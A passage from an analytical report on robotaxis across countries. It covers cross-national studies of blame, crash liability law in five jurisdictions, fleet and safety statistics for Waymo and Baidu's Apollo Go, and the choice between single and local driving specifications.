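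Komatsu and colleagues conclude that blame follows the same pattern in both countries, but their samples could easily have missed a difference between the countries as large as the ten-point effect. The researchers also excluded participants who said that a robot can't be blamed or that its designers should be. These participants made up 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who read about the robot. If they had all rated the robot's blame at zero, its average for doing nothing would have been about 19, and the gap would have shrunk by more than half. Carmakers should be particularly interested in these participants because some blamed the robot's designers.

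Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, found the opposite pattern in a military case. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends out an aircraft whose pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers. In all three countries, people held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The total responsibility assigned to pilot and general stayed about the same, so people seem to have shifted it from the pilot to the general.

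The difference between the human and AI pilots was 1.22 standard deviations in Germany, 0.80 in Japan and 0.62 in the United States. The variation between countries wasn't statistically significant, but only about 50 people in each country read each version. Chance alone could easily make two countries' results differ by half a standard deviation.

None of these studies compares how much people in different countries blame the state for permitting the vehicle, or the victim for stepping into its path. The poll provides almost the only comparison of how much they blame the maker.

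### Why countries might differ

Individualism is the usual explanation. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* summarises earlier research in which Americans tended to hold individuals personally responsible, while East Asians took more account of the situation. The mine experiment fits this pattern, with Americans giving an average of 37 points of blame and the Japanese 27, counting humans and robots together. Individualism doesn't explain why people in China and South Korea hold a passenger responsible for a car he can't control.

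*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a study from another field, also counts against a simple division between East and West. It asked people in four countries about a blogger who had published harmful disinformation. Whether the blogger had used AI to produce the post had a clear effect on blame in the United Kingdom, a slight effect in China, and no significant effect in the United States or Singapore.

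Japanese participants attributed more mental capacity to robots than Americans did, but assigned less blame overall. On ten-point scales, they rated robots' capacity for feelings at 3.5 and for thought and self-control at 7.3, while Americans rated them at 2.2 and 6.0. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people blame machines more when they see them as agents with minds. Komatsu and colleagues found that these ratings also didn't explain why fewer Japanese than Americans rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement.

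Trust in institutions may also affect whom people blame. People may be willing to wait for an investigation if they expect it to be honest, and may otherwise blame whichever company they already dislike. None of the studies comparing countries reports testing this.

A decisive study would describe the same robotaxi crash to representative samples in at least six countries, including several with similar levels of individualism but different levels of trust in courts and regulators. It would vary whether a person or a machine was driving and whether the pedestrian had the right of way. Participants would rate how much they blame the machine, maker, operator, passenger, state and victim, then say who should pay and who should be punished. They would also answer questions about individualism, trust and machines, so researchers could test the explanations both within and between countries.

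Such a study would have to be large. To compare how much more two countries blame machines than humans, researchers need four averages, one for each kind of driver in each country. If ratings have a standard deviation of s and n people contribute to each average, the comparison has a standard error of

2s / √n

If the standard deviation is 30 points, as is typical in the mine experiment, the researchers would need about 1,100 people for each average to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

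### When one machine's mistake counts against the others

A company can also suffer from a crash it had no part in. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told 720 Americans about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for late work. Participants who read that version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether human or chatbot.

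In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked about AIs or humans in general. When the AI behaved badly, people still thought worse of AIs in general, but the human's bad behaviour didn't affect their view of humans in general. This may be because people know many humans and have a much vaguer idea of AIs. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others on government welfare decisions, in which an AI's error damaged the reputation of other AIs more than a human's error damaged that of other humans.

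If the same thing happens with cars, a careful company in Hamburg could lose some passengers after another company's crash in Phoenix. The effect might be strongest where nobody has ridden in a robotaxi, because people there know robotaxis only from the news. It might also be weak, since people can easily dismiss a crash by a foreign company on foreign roads. Researchers could test this by giving people in several countries the same crash report and changing only the company and the place. Careful companies have a selfish reason to support strict minimum standards for everyone, because a careless competitor's mistakes may drive away their passengers.

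### A pedestrian crosses on red

Suppose a robotaxi with a passenger but no driver kills a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and its records show that it braked half a second late. Few courts have applied their rules to a driverless car, but existing laws give a fairly good idea of what would happen.

| | Who pays the family | If the car made no mistake | Who might be prosecuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
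| Germany | The operating company's insurer | Possibly nothing | The technical supervisor or engineers |
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer, once the car is authorised as self-driving | Probably nothing | The company or its managers |
| Japan | The operating company's insurer | Nothing, if the company can prove it | The person supervising the service, or engineers |
| China | The vehicle's insurer, then its owner or operator | A small part of the loss | Staff who broke safety rules |
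| California | The company or its insurer | Nothing | The company or staff, if criminally negligent |

Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, here the robotaxi company, liable even without fault. The pedestrian's own fault reduces the payment. If a court puts 70% of the fault on the pedestrian and the family has lost €100,000, the insurer pays €30,000. An adult who walks out on red in front of a faultless car may get nothing, but courts don't normally count fault against a child under ten. German prosecutors can charge people but not companies, so they would look at the engineers and the technical supervisor, who by law must be able to switch the car off remotely.

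Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays first when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The payment is reduced if the victim was partly at fault. This applies only to vehicles the government recognises as self-driving. The Law Commission's proposals, presented at an IATSS symposium, would free the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives, and emphasise safety rather than blame. A newer Act from 2024, much of which is not yet in force, largely follows these proposals but makes it a crime for companies to hide or falsify safety information. The rules for cars with no responsible person inside are still under discussion. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is Responsible in the Era Without Drivers?* reports that British and South Korean engineers discussed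 them in London in April 2026.

In Japan, the operator has to pay unless it proves that it wasn't negligent, that someone else was, and that the vehicle had no defect. The late braking would make this hard to prove. Japanese courts usually start by assigning 70% of the fault to a pedestrian who crosses on red in front of a car with a green light, but compulsory insurance reduces its payout by only a fifth at that level of fault, so the family may get more than 30% of its loss. The operator could try to recover its costs from the maker. In a 2020 article about cars with a driver, Ellrott, Nepaulsingh and Matsushita, lawyers at Freshfields, wrote that the maker could probably reduce what it owes by pointing to the driver's negligence. The maker of a robotaxi can't do that, because there is no driver.

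Under China's Road Traffic Safety Law, the vehicle's side pays less if the pedestrian was at fault, but it may still have to pay up to 10% of the loss that compulsory insurance doesn't cover, even if it did nothing wrong. In Shenzhen, local rules require the owner or manager of a driverless car to pay first, and let them recover the money from the maker if the car was defective. When a crash kills one person, the usual traffic crime applies only if the accused bears the main or full responsibility, so a conviction is unlikely if the pedestrian was mostly at fault.

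In California, the family would have to show that the company was negligent or the car defective, and a jury would divide the fault. If the jury assigned 70% to the pedestrian, the family would recover 30% of its loss. The World Economic Forum's *Who is to blame if a self-driving car crashes?* (2022) reports that California charged a man with vehicular manslaughter after a crash that killed two people. Because his car was a Tesla on Autopilot, he was legally its driver, so the case doesn't show that a robotaxi passenger could be charged. California can also prosecute companies for manslaughter, as it did with the electricity company PG&E after a wildfire, but braking half a second late falls far short of criminal negligence.

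The passenger owes nothing in any of these places just for taking the ride. But if people in China and South Korea react to a real crash as they did in the experiments, some will still hold the passenger partly responsible. A company can help by keeping the passenger's name private and saying at once that the passenger had no control over the car.

A remote supervisor has more to fear, because prosecutors may investigate them and the public may already blame them. A supervisor who needs two seconds to notice the problem and react can't prevent most crashes of this kind, because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. The company should therefore give supervisors only tasks they can do in time, and keep records of when the car requested help.

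The company may also seem mean even if it obeys the law. In Liu's experiments, people wanted victims of automation to get more compensation, but the law in all five places lets an insurer reduce the payout by the pedestrian's share of the fault. Nobody has tested in any of these countries how much of that extra sympathy remains when the victim crossed on red.

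## Checking surveys against robotaxi operation

In international surveys, people in China are among the keenest on driverless cars, while Americans are more uncomfortable than average. Yet robotaxis have had an easier time in San Francisco than in Wuhan, although public opinion is probably not the main reason.

### Where robotaxis carry the public

Waymo runs most of the driverless taxis in the United States. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026) and has roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). More than 1,200 of them are in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, but Road to Autonomy's *100%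 of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* reports that its San Francisco rides were still free.

Herger estimates that Waymo gives about 4 million rides a month, extrapolating from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. This estimate is probably too high. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in all of California in September, and many of those must have been in Los Angeles. If cars in other states are as busy as those in California, the national total is just under 3 million a month.

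China's largest service is Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu. Baidu says the service has reached 30 cities worldwide, but 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) points out that it is only testing in some of them. ACS (2026) reports 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) says the cars drove about 34 million km from July to September 2026. Waymo drove 54 million km in California alone in the same three months.

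Apollo Go's driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in that quarter. Baidu doesn't publish the number of orders or cars there, so outsiders can't tell whether each car became busier or Baidu added cars. Pony.ai, a Chinese rival, reported 23 orders a day for each of its newest cars in Shenzhen. Waymo's Californian cars give about 24 rides a day each, if Herger's fleet figures are right. These similar rates don't show that people in Shenzhen and California are equally keen on robotaxis, because a company can keep adding cars until each gets just enough rides to keep it busy.

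Apollo Go started a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, DoNews reported. It also carries paying passengers in Dubai, where 杨 says it has doubled its fleet. It is still testing on Hong Kong's airport island.

Surveys can't yet be checked against robotaxi operation in London or Tokyo. Waymo plans to operate in Japan and several European countries, but its London cars still have specialists behind the wheel. Baidu is also testing in London and, according to FintecDaily, plans to carry the public there in 2027.

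### Permits, remote help and public data

Two agencies approve robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the vehicle and the conditions in which it may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves the passenger service. Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026 to serve more of the state and use a new vehicle. CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August, after the DMV had approved the vehicle.

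A company with a full deployment permit must file data on its trips every quarter, including the census tracts where they took place. The CPUC also requires counts of collisions, traffic citations, complaints, and pick-ups or drop-offs more than 18 inches (46 cm) from the kerb. Companies in the pilot programme report only totals, such as mileage and waiting time. The DMV requires a public report on each crash within ten business days.

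The public data is still incomplete. Waymo redacts the number of trips in each census tract, and Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* notes that California, unlike Texas, publishes no current list of registered vehicles. Tesla has a charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds, so it has none of these reporting duties for its Californian rides. California therefore has no statistics on Tesla to compare with its detailed data on Waymo.

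In Chinese cities, a company needs permission to remove the driver, use particular roads, charge fares and add cars. Much less information reaches the public than in California. For *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) wanted to compare China with the United States. They could use 290 Californian crash reports but found no open Chinese database, so they sent observers to ride in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks and record every emergency stop.

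Remote supervision also differs between countries. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California from July to September, or about 4 times per 100 rides. China's mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June, would require a car to cope by itself when its connection is poor or remote help fails. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (a July 2026 article on the Wuhan stoppage), Apollo Go must show it can do this to regain the city's trust. London's trials provide little evidence on remote supervision, because a specialist in the driving seat can take over at once.

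### What rides and complaints can show

September was Waymo's busiest month in California, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. This is good evidence that many people will pay to ride, which no questionnaire can establish. But those riders could still be a small share of Californians. If the average customer took five rides that month, there were about 306,000 customers, less than 1% of the state's population. A survey could therefore be correct in finding that most Californians are unwilling to ride.

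Ride counts also depend on the service a company offers, so they can fall without any change in people's attitudes to driverless cars. Weekly rides in July and August were about 9% lower than in June, probably in part because Waymo had stopped using freeways in the spring and returned to them gradually from the end of July. Repeat rides at full price would be better evidence of lasting acceptance.

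Some complaints come from people who never chose to ride, so complaints could cover a group that ride counts miss. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives 13 complaints per 100,000 trips in California for the last quarter of 2025. Hubbard reports that complaints rose in the third quarter of 2026, even though collisions fell. The cars may have become more annoying, but they also drove 18% farther than in the previous quarter, mostly because of cars travelling empty. Residents who object to empty cars circling the block would have had more to complain about. Dividing complaints by rides would make the increase look larger, because rides fell by 3%.

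The number of complaints also depends on how easily people can complain and what happens when they do. A passenger can use the app, but a cyclist stuck behind a stalled car may not know whom to contact. In May 2024, after complaints that Apollo Go was seriously disrupting traffic, the company called them untrue and went to the police, according to DoNews. That response might discourage other people from complaining. A low number of complaints in one city is therefore weak evidence that its residents are happier with robotaxis than those of another.

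Vandalism is even harder to interpret. Gioino (2026) includes a photograph of a Waymo car burning in Los Angeles in June 2025, during clashes between protesters and police outside a federal building. The protest wasn't about robotaxis, and an empty car is easy to burn. In 2023, activists in San Francisco who did object to robotaxis disabled them by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. Since a dozen people with cones can stop a lot of cars, this showed only that some residents were strongly opposed.

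### When the cars stopped

Robotaxis have blocked streets in both San Francisco and Wuhan, and each city had a fleet of roughly a thousand cars or more. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents from emergency calls, complaints to the city, and reports from fire and transit staff, counting several calls about the same car as one incident. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the time Waymo says it suspended service, so ending new rides didn't clear the streets.

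Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in Wuhan just before 9 pm on 31 March 2026. At least 100 stopped, according to a police officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That was about a tenth of the city's fleet, which Caixin Global (2026) puts at more than 1,000. Some cars stopped on fast roads, and other drivers ran into a few of them, though police reported no injuries. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Lu said he was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides, and that his emergency calls from the car kept cutting off.

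| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent cause | Power cut and dark traffic lights | Lost connection to Baidu's servers |
| Recorded scale | 42 separate incidents | At least 100 cars |
| Service afterwards | Back the next day | Suspended across the city, partly back from August |
| Later decision on permits | Larger Californian service area approved in August | New licences halted across China |

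San Francisco also got a fuller explanation than Wuhan. Waymo at first claimed that its data on stopped cars was confidential, but later chose to disclose it in a filing to the CPUC. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reported three days after the Wuhan stoppage that the company had made no formal public response. In September, FintecDaily found that Baidu still hadn't published the detailed cause or what it had fixed.

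Chinese regulators reacted far more strongly. In addition to the suspension in Wuhan, they paused new licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. By August, people could order cars again in three outer districts of Wuhan, although users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local officials said Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

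None of this shows that people in Wuhan are less tolerant than people in San Francisco. The Wuhan stoppage left passengers among fast traffic, and the fault was apparently Baidu's own, while Waymo could blame a power cut. China's national government can also stop new licences everywhere at once, which a Californian agency can't do. Reuters found renewed debate on Chinese social media about whether robotaxis were ready, but the headline of 王 (2026), *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, describes Wuhan residents calling for the cars to come back. A headline is weaker evidence than a poll, but a long suspension doesn't prove that residents wanted one.

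### When the cars hit people

The best-known American case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The California Public Utilities Commission approved its driverless passenger service in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

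The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information by not at first showing officials the dragging. Cruise disputed this but soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Press coverage focused on both the injury and what Cruise had told officials.

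Waymo kept its permits and then grew in the same city. The Californian authorities evidently saw the problem as specific to Cruise rather than as a reason to stop all robotaxis, and enough passengers agreed for Waymo to succeed. If Cruise had described the whole crash on the first day, its suspension might have been shorter.

In December 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, and the service there stopped. This local suspension resembles the American response to Cruise more than the national halt after the fault in Wuhan, where nobody was hurt. Regulators may have worried more about Wuhan because a fault that stops a hundred cars at once could stop thousands as fleets grow.

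Several Chinese robotaxi companies slowed their expansion after the Wuhan stoppage, according to Caixin reporting cited by 虎嗅网. Reuters' coverage of the stoppage also mentioned an Apollo Go car that fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, a Pony.ai car that caught fire in Beijing, and Waymo's trouble in San Francisco. Coverage like this could spread distrust from one company to another, as in the experiments with AI assistants.

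### Whether riding changes minds

People who have ridden in autonomous vehicles usually like them. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* (Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues, 2021) surveyed passengers on small automated shuttles in Norway, Finland, Estonia and Poland between 2017 and 2019. On a scale of 1 to 7, passengers rated road safety and personal security on board very positively overall.

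This was a survey of volunteers on a free ride. Just over 800 of more than 15,000 passengers answered, and nobody asked them what they had thought beforehand. Collection methods also differed between the four cities. Passengers in Helsinki used tablets on the bus, while those in Gdansk filled in paper forms, sometimes with help from the safety operator. Passengers in Kongsberg could win a smartwatch. Differences between the countries' results could come from any of these arrangements, or from the routes and vehicles.

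Every shuttle also had an operator who could take over. Bellone and colleagues cite a survey of about 900 students and staff in Philadelphia in which more than two-thirds would choose a driverless bus over an ordinary one if an operator was on board, but only 13% would ride without an operator. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports that Toronto residents would likewise let Waymo test its cars in the city only with a human behind the wheel. A pleasant trip on a supervised shuttle may therefore do little to prepare people for vehicles without an operator.

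Riders may view robotaxis more favourably than non-riders simply because people who already like them are more likely to ride. Suppose that in a city of 1,000 adults, 300 like robotaxis, 700 dislike them, and riding changes nobody's mind. If half of those who like them take a ride (150 people), as do 5% of those who dislike them (35 people), then 81% of riders are favourable (150 of 185), compared with 18% of non-riders (150 of 815). The gap is 63 percentage points.

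Many people are also wrong about whether they have ridden. Moran (2026), in *I have been in a driverless car… probably!*, reports that 11.5% of 1,000 people in the UK said they had been in a self-driving vehicle, but follow-up questions suggested that only 6% really had. This mistake makes riders and non-riders look more alike. If 60% of real riders were favourable and 20% of everyone else, the group claiming to have ridden would be only 41% favourable:

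(6 × 60% + 5.5 × 20%) / 11.5 ≈ 41%

A real gap of 40 points would shrink to 21. Selection and false memories therefore distort the comparison in opposite directions, and researchers can't assume they cancel out.

National trends don't resolve the question either. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports on an October survey in which Americans seemed to be growing more open to the cars. But YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that people's impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them would consider using it. Someone can think less of a company after reading about its stalled cars and still want a ride. Researchers would also have to compare cities with and without the service before attributing either trend to experience.

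People in Wuhan still had doubts about robotaxis while living near them. A survey by He and colleagues in September 2023, when driverless taxis had been carrying passengers there for about a year, found that 80% of respondents thought a human would handle an emergency more safely than the car's software, and 90% had some concern about the vehicles. The researchers call these attitudes pessimistic, but 69% were only "slightly concerned" and could still want the service. Most respondents were under 40 and had a degree, and the researchers had no earlier survey for comparison.

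London could provide a better test because researchers have measured opinion before the launch. In a June 2026 poll for the Greater London Authority, 29% supported introducing the vehicles and 42% opposed it. The share who said they would be likely to use one was also 29%. The most common worry, shared by 48%, was how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found in November that most were uncomfortable, though they tended to think the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

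Researchers could survey the same Londoners again a year after the robotaxi service opens and ask people in Manchester the same questions. If support rose by 11 points in London and 6 in Manchester, about 5 points of London's rise might be due to having robotaxis in the city, and the rest to national news or other changes.

Researchers could use robotaxi waiting lists to test how riding affects acceptance. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, it let people in gradually after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). If a company chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare people invited early with people still waiting. Both groups would have wanted to ride, so any difference would come from the invitation. This wouldn't show how riding affects people who would never sign up, but researchers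 could offer free rides to some of them at random.

### No deaths in 50 million kilometres

Safety records should provide firmer evidence than opinions, but deaths are too rare to show much about a small fleet. If a fleet causes r deaths per kilometre on average, and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in d kilometres is

e^(−rd)

The 95% upper limit is the death rate at which a fleet would still have a 5% chance of causing no deaths. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

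r = ln(20) / d ≈ 3 / d

The limit for 50 million km without a death is 3 / 50,000,000, or 60 deaths per billion km. American roads had about 7.5 deaths per billion km in 2024, so the record does not rule out a fleet eight times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Drivers at the American rate would have a 69% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

This makes Baidu's safety claim hard to assess. Its head, Li Yanhong, said in November that robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go had covered more than 240 million km without a driver by the middle of 2026. Even if none of those trips had killed anyone, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 12 per billion km. Showing a death rate a tenth of the American one would take about 4 billion km without a death. Li may have been counting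 something other than deaths, but outsiders can't check without public crash data.

Injury crashes happen often enough to be more useful. If human drivers have one injury crash per million km, they would have about 50 in the same 50 million km. If a robotaxi fleet had 25 over that distance, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 16 to 37 crashes, or 0.32 to 0.74 per million km. The top of that range is about a quarter below the human rate.

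The fleet could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still kill more, if it prevented many gentle bumps at traffic lights but occasionally failed at high speed. Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful intermediate measure because they are more serious than most injury crashes and much more common than deaths. Waymo compares its injury crashes and airbag crashes with human benchmarks for each city, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) describes data up to September 2025 from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Those 127 million miles (about 204 million km) are enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries.

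### Comparing one zone with another

California's collision counts can't be compared with those benchmarks, because the CPUC counts any contact, however minor, while human drivers rarely report a scraped mirror. Waymo reported 201 collisions there from July to September, or 6.0 per million miles (3.7 per million km). A robotaxi fleet could have a higher reported collision rate than human drivers while injuring far fewer people.

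The choice of denominator also affects the results. Collisions fell by about 42% per mile from the previous quarter but only 29% per ride, because the cars drove more miles without passengers. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of the miles. Empty cars also lower the injury rate per kilometre because nobody is inside to get hurt, whereas every human-driven car has at least a driver. An operator with fewer empty trips could therefore report more injuries per kilometre even if its cars drove equally well.

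Roads and habits also differ. Waymo's pause on freeways changed the mix of roads within one year in one state. Apollo Go returned first to the outskirts of Wuhan, where traffic is lighter than in the centre. In Britain, pedestrians may legally cross almost anywhere. McNamara, who represents London's black-cab drivers and so has an interest in the matter, told Fortune (2026) that it is "virtually impossible" to drive in London without somebody walking out in front of you.

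In Wuhan, He and colleagues recorded 367 emergency stops and 85 cases in which the automated system disengaged. An emergency stop may mean that the car reacted well to someone cutting in, or that it was following too closely. Their 290 Californian cases were crashes, so the counts don't show whether the cars were safer in Wuhan or California.

A regulator in London could ask Waymo how its rate of injury crashes compares with that of human drivers on American streets where speeds and pedestrian numbers are similar to London's. The figures should separate injuries to people outside the car from injuries to passengers, because trips without passengers would otherwise make the cars look safer. If Chinese regulators required the same figures from Baidu, London could compare the two companies before either carried its first passenger there without a driver.

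## Choosing between one specification and several

A company that already runs robotaxis in Phoenix and wants to carry passengers in London and Tokyo has to decide how much of the cars' behaviour to change. It could keep the existing behaviour wherever the law allows, or write a new specification for each country. It could also follow the strictest rule found anywhere, keep a fixed core and adjust a few settings locally, or train the software on local driving. International rules allow all five options.

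### What international rules settle

The UN's vehicle forum approved two parallel texts in June 2026. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the United States, China and the other parties to a 1998 agreement have to write into domestic law before it takes effect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that decides it can't do so has to tell the UN why. Vorano's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada must now develop its own rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations and that any country may keep stricter rules.

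The other text, Regulation No. 185, is for members of a 1958 agreement to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to the United Nations notice, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within the six months. A member that objects, or says it won't apply the regulation yet, isn't bound by it.

Neither text specifies how a car should behave at a crossing. Sidley quotes a draft requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and another that it should try to make unavoidable collisions less severe. The draft sets no numerical limits. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a Japanese official's explanation that the rules depend more on safety cases, company safety management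 and monitoring after launch than on pass/fail tests. A car that waits two seconds for a hesitant pedestrian and one that waits ten could both comply. Whether a car caused a collision also depends partly on who had priority, which is a matter of national law.

UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, but countries still write those rules. Since 2022, an amendment to the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) has let an automated system take the place of the required driver, but only if the system complies with domestic rules, including national and local laws, and only in the territory where they apply. Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers approval of the driving system but leaves its operation in traffic to the member states. A manufacturer could therefore have European approval for a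 car that is not yet allowed to drive itself in some European countries.

AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, wanted the UN text to explicitly require compliance with local traffic law. It also asked for documents showing how each system handles differences between places, and for a way to send cars temporary rules, such as those for roadworks. But it also wants countries to accept each other's findings about how well a system drives. Both are possible only if manufacturers separate their evidence about general driving from their evidence about local law, which is easier if the specification also separates the two.

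China is adding much more detail. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will build on the UN text and set more specific requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Chinese method for testing compliance with traffic rules that has 398 criteria and holds automated cars to the same rules as human drivers.

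A separate engineering standard, IEEE 2846 (2022), covers what developers of self-driving cars should assume about other road users. For common situations, it lists the aspects of their movement that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It doesn't set the values, so developers or governments have to choose them.

Those values greatly affect how fast the car can safely travel. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 3 metres from the path of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.7 seconds to stop. Someone who steps out at 1.5 metres per second reaches its path in 2 seconds, but someone who runs out at 3.5 metres per second reaches it in 0.9 seconds. To stop in time for the runner, the car would have to be travelling at about 9 km/h. Both pedestrian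 speeds are reasonable assumptions, and a developer could defend either under the standard.

### Five ways to build it

Using one specification everywhere means, in practice, changing only what the law requires, so a car from Phoenix would keep left in London. All the evidence is then about one car. If five countries each had a different version and each wanted separate proof of fewer than 1 death per billion kilometres, the cars would have to cover 15 billion kilometres without a death instead of 3 billion. A single version also prevents a company from selling a worse car where the regulator is weaker. But it fails wherever safety depends on habits that local road users share, such as who goes first at a crossing.

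Rules often can't be ranked by strictness, so a company can't always just follow the strictest one found anywhere. Where it can, this sounds safer and saves the company from arguing with each regulator about whether its car is careful enough. But when an ambulance approaches on a busy German motorway, drivers have to open a lane between the leftmost lane and the others, while Japanese drivers pull over to the left, and neither rule is stricter than the other.

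Even where one country's rule is stricter, using it abroad can be dangerous. Japanese drivers normally have to stop at a railway level crossing even if no train is coming. A car that did this in Germany would surprise the driver behind. The strictest rule can also hold up traffic. German drivers must leave 2 metres when passing a cyclist outside towns. If the cyclist takes up the first metre of the road and the car is 2 metres wide, passing takes 5 metres of road. On a street 4.5 metres wide, a car set to always leave 2 metres would follow a cyclist at 15 km/h to the end of the street. Over 500 metres this adds a minute compared with driving at 30 km/h, and some of the drivers behind will try to overtake both the car and the cyclist.

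With a fixed core and local parameters, the company writes the safety rules and their ranking once, adds each country's traffic law, and allows a few settings to vary within stated limits. Most of the evidence then carries over from one country to the next, but the company has to show that the core is safe at every permitted combination of settings. Ten parameters with three possible values each can be combined in 59,049 ways, which is a good reason to allow only a few. This option is also easy to abuse. If passengers in one city complain about slow journeys, someone may propose reducing the distance kept from pedestrians and justify the change as a matter of local culture.

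A separate specification for each country makes most sense when the rules affect each other so much that they can't be changed one at a time. For example, drivers in one country might creep forward at crossings to claim priority, so that pedestrians trust only a car that has stopped completely. Engineers would then have to reconsider approach speed, stopping position and waiting time together for that country. National authorities could also approve the whole document without accepting another country's priorities. The main drawback is upkeep. If a fault affects 20 versions and each takes one team two weeks to repair and retest, a company with four teams needs ten weeks to fix them all. The last countries to get the repair would probably be small markets, whose residents would be exposed to a known fault for longest.

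Finally, a company can train its software on local driving. Software can learn from examples many habits that are hard to write down, such as rolling forward slightly to show another driver that you intend to go first. But it is hard to find out what the software has learned. Japan has raised this problem with the UN's experts on automated driving, in a paper on end-to-end systems that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. In these systems, one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan says they respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but warns that their decisions are hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

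Software trained on local driving will also copy local drivers' bad habits. When the Japan Automobile Federation watched crossings without traffic lights in 2018, only 8.6% of drivers stopped for a waiting pedestrian, although the law required all of them to. A system that copied those drivers would have broken the law more than nine times in ten when a pedestrian was waiting. By 2024, 53% of drivers stopped, so the system would also have been out of date.

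Drivers can have worse habits than impatience, such as racial bias. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015), Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found that twice as many cars in Portland, Oregon, passed Black men waiting to cross as passed white men, and that the Black men waited about a third longer. Software trained on such driving could learn to do the same without anyone at the company intending it or noticing.

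A company can limit this risk by using local driving data only to set values within a fixed core of rules, as Censi and colleagues suggested for the gap between the car and an obstacle. The software could then learn from local drivers how early to brake for a crossing, but whether it stops would be fixed by the rules. This approach is less flexible than pure learning, but it is the easiest to defend to a regulator.

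### Changing behaviour at a border

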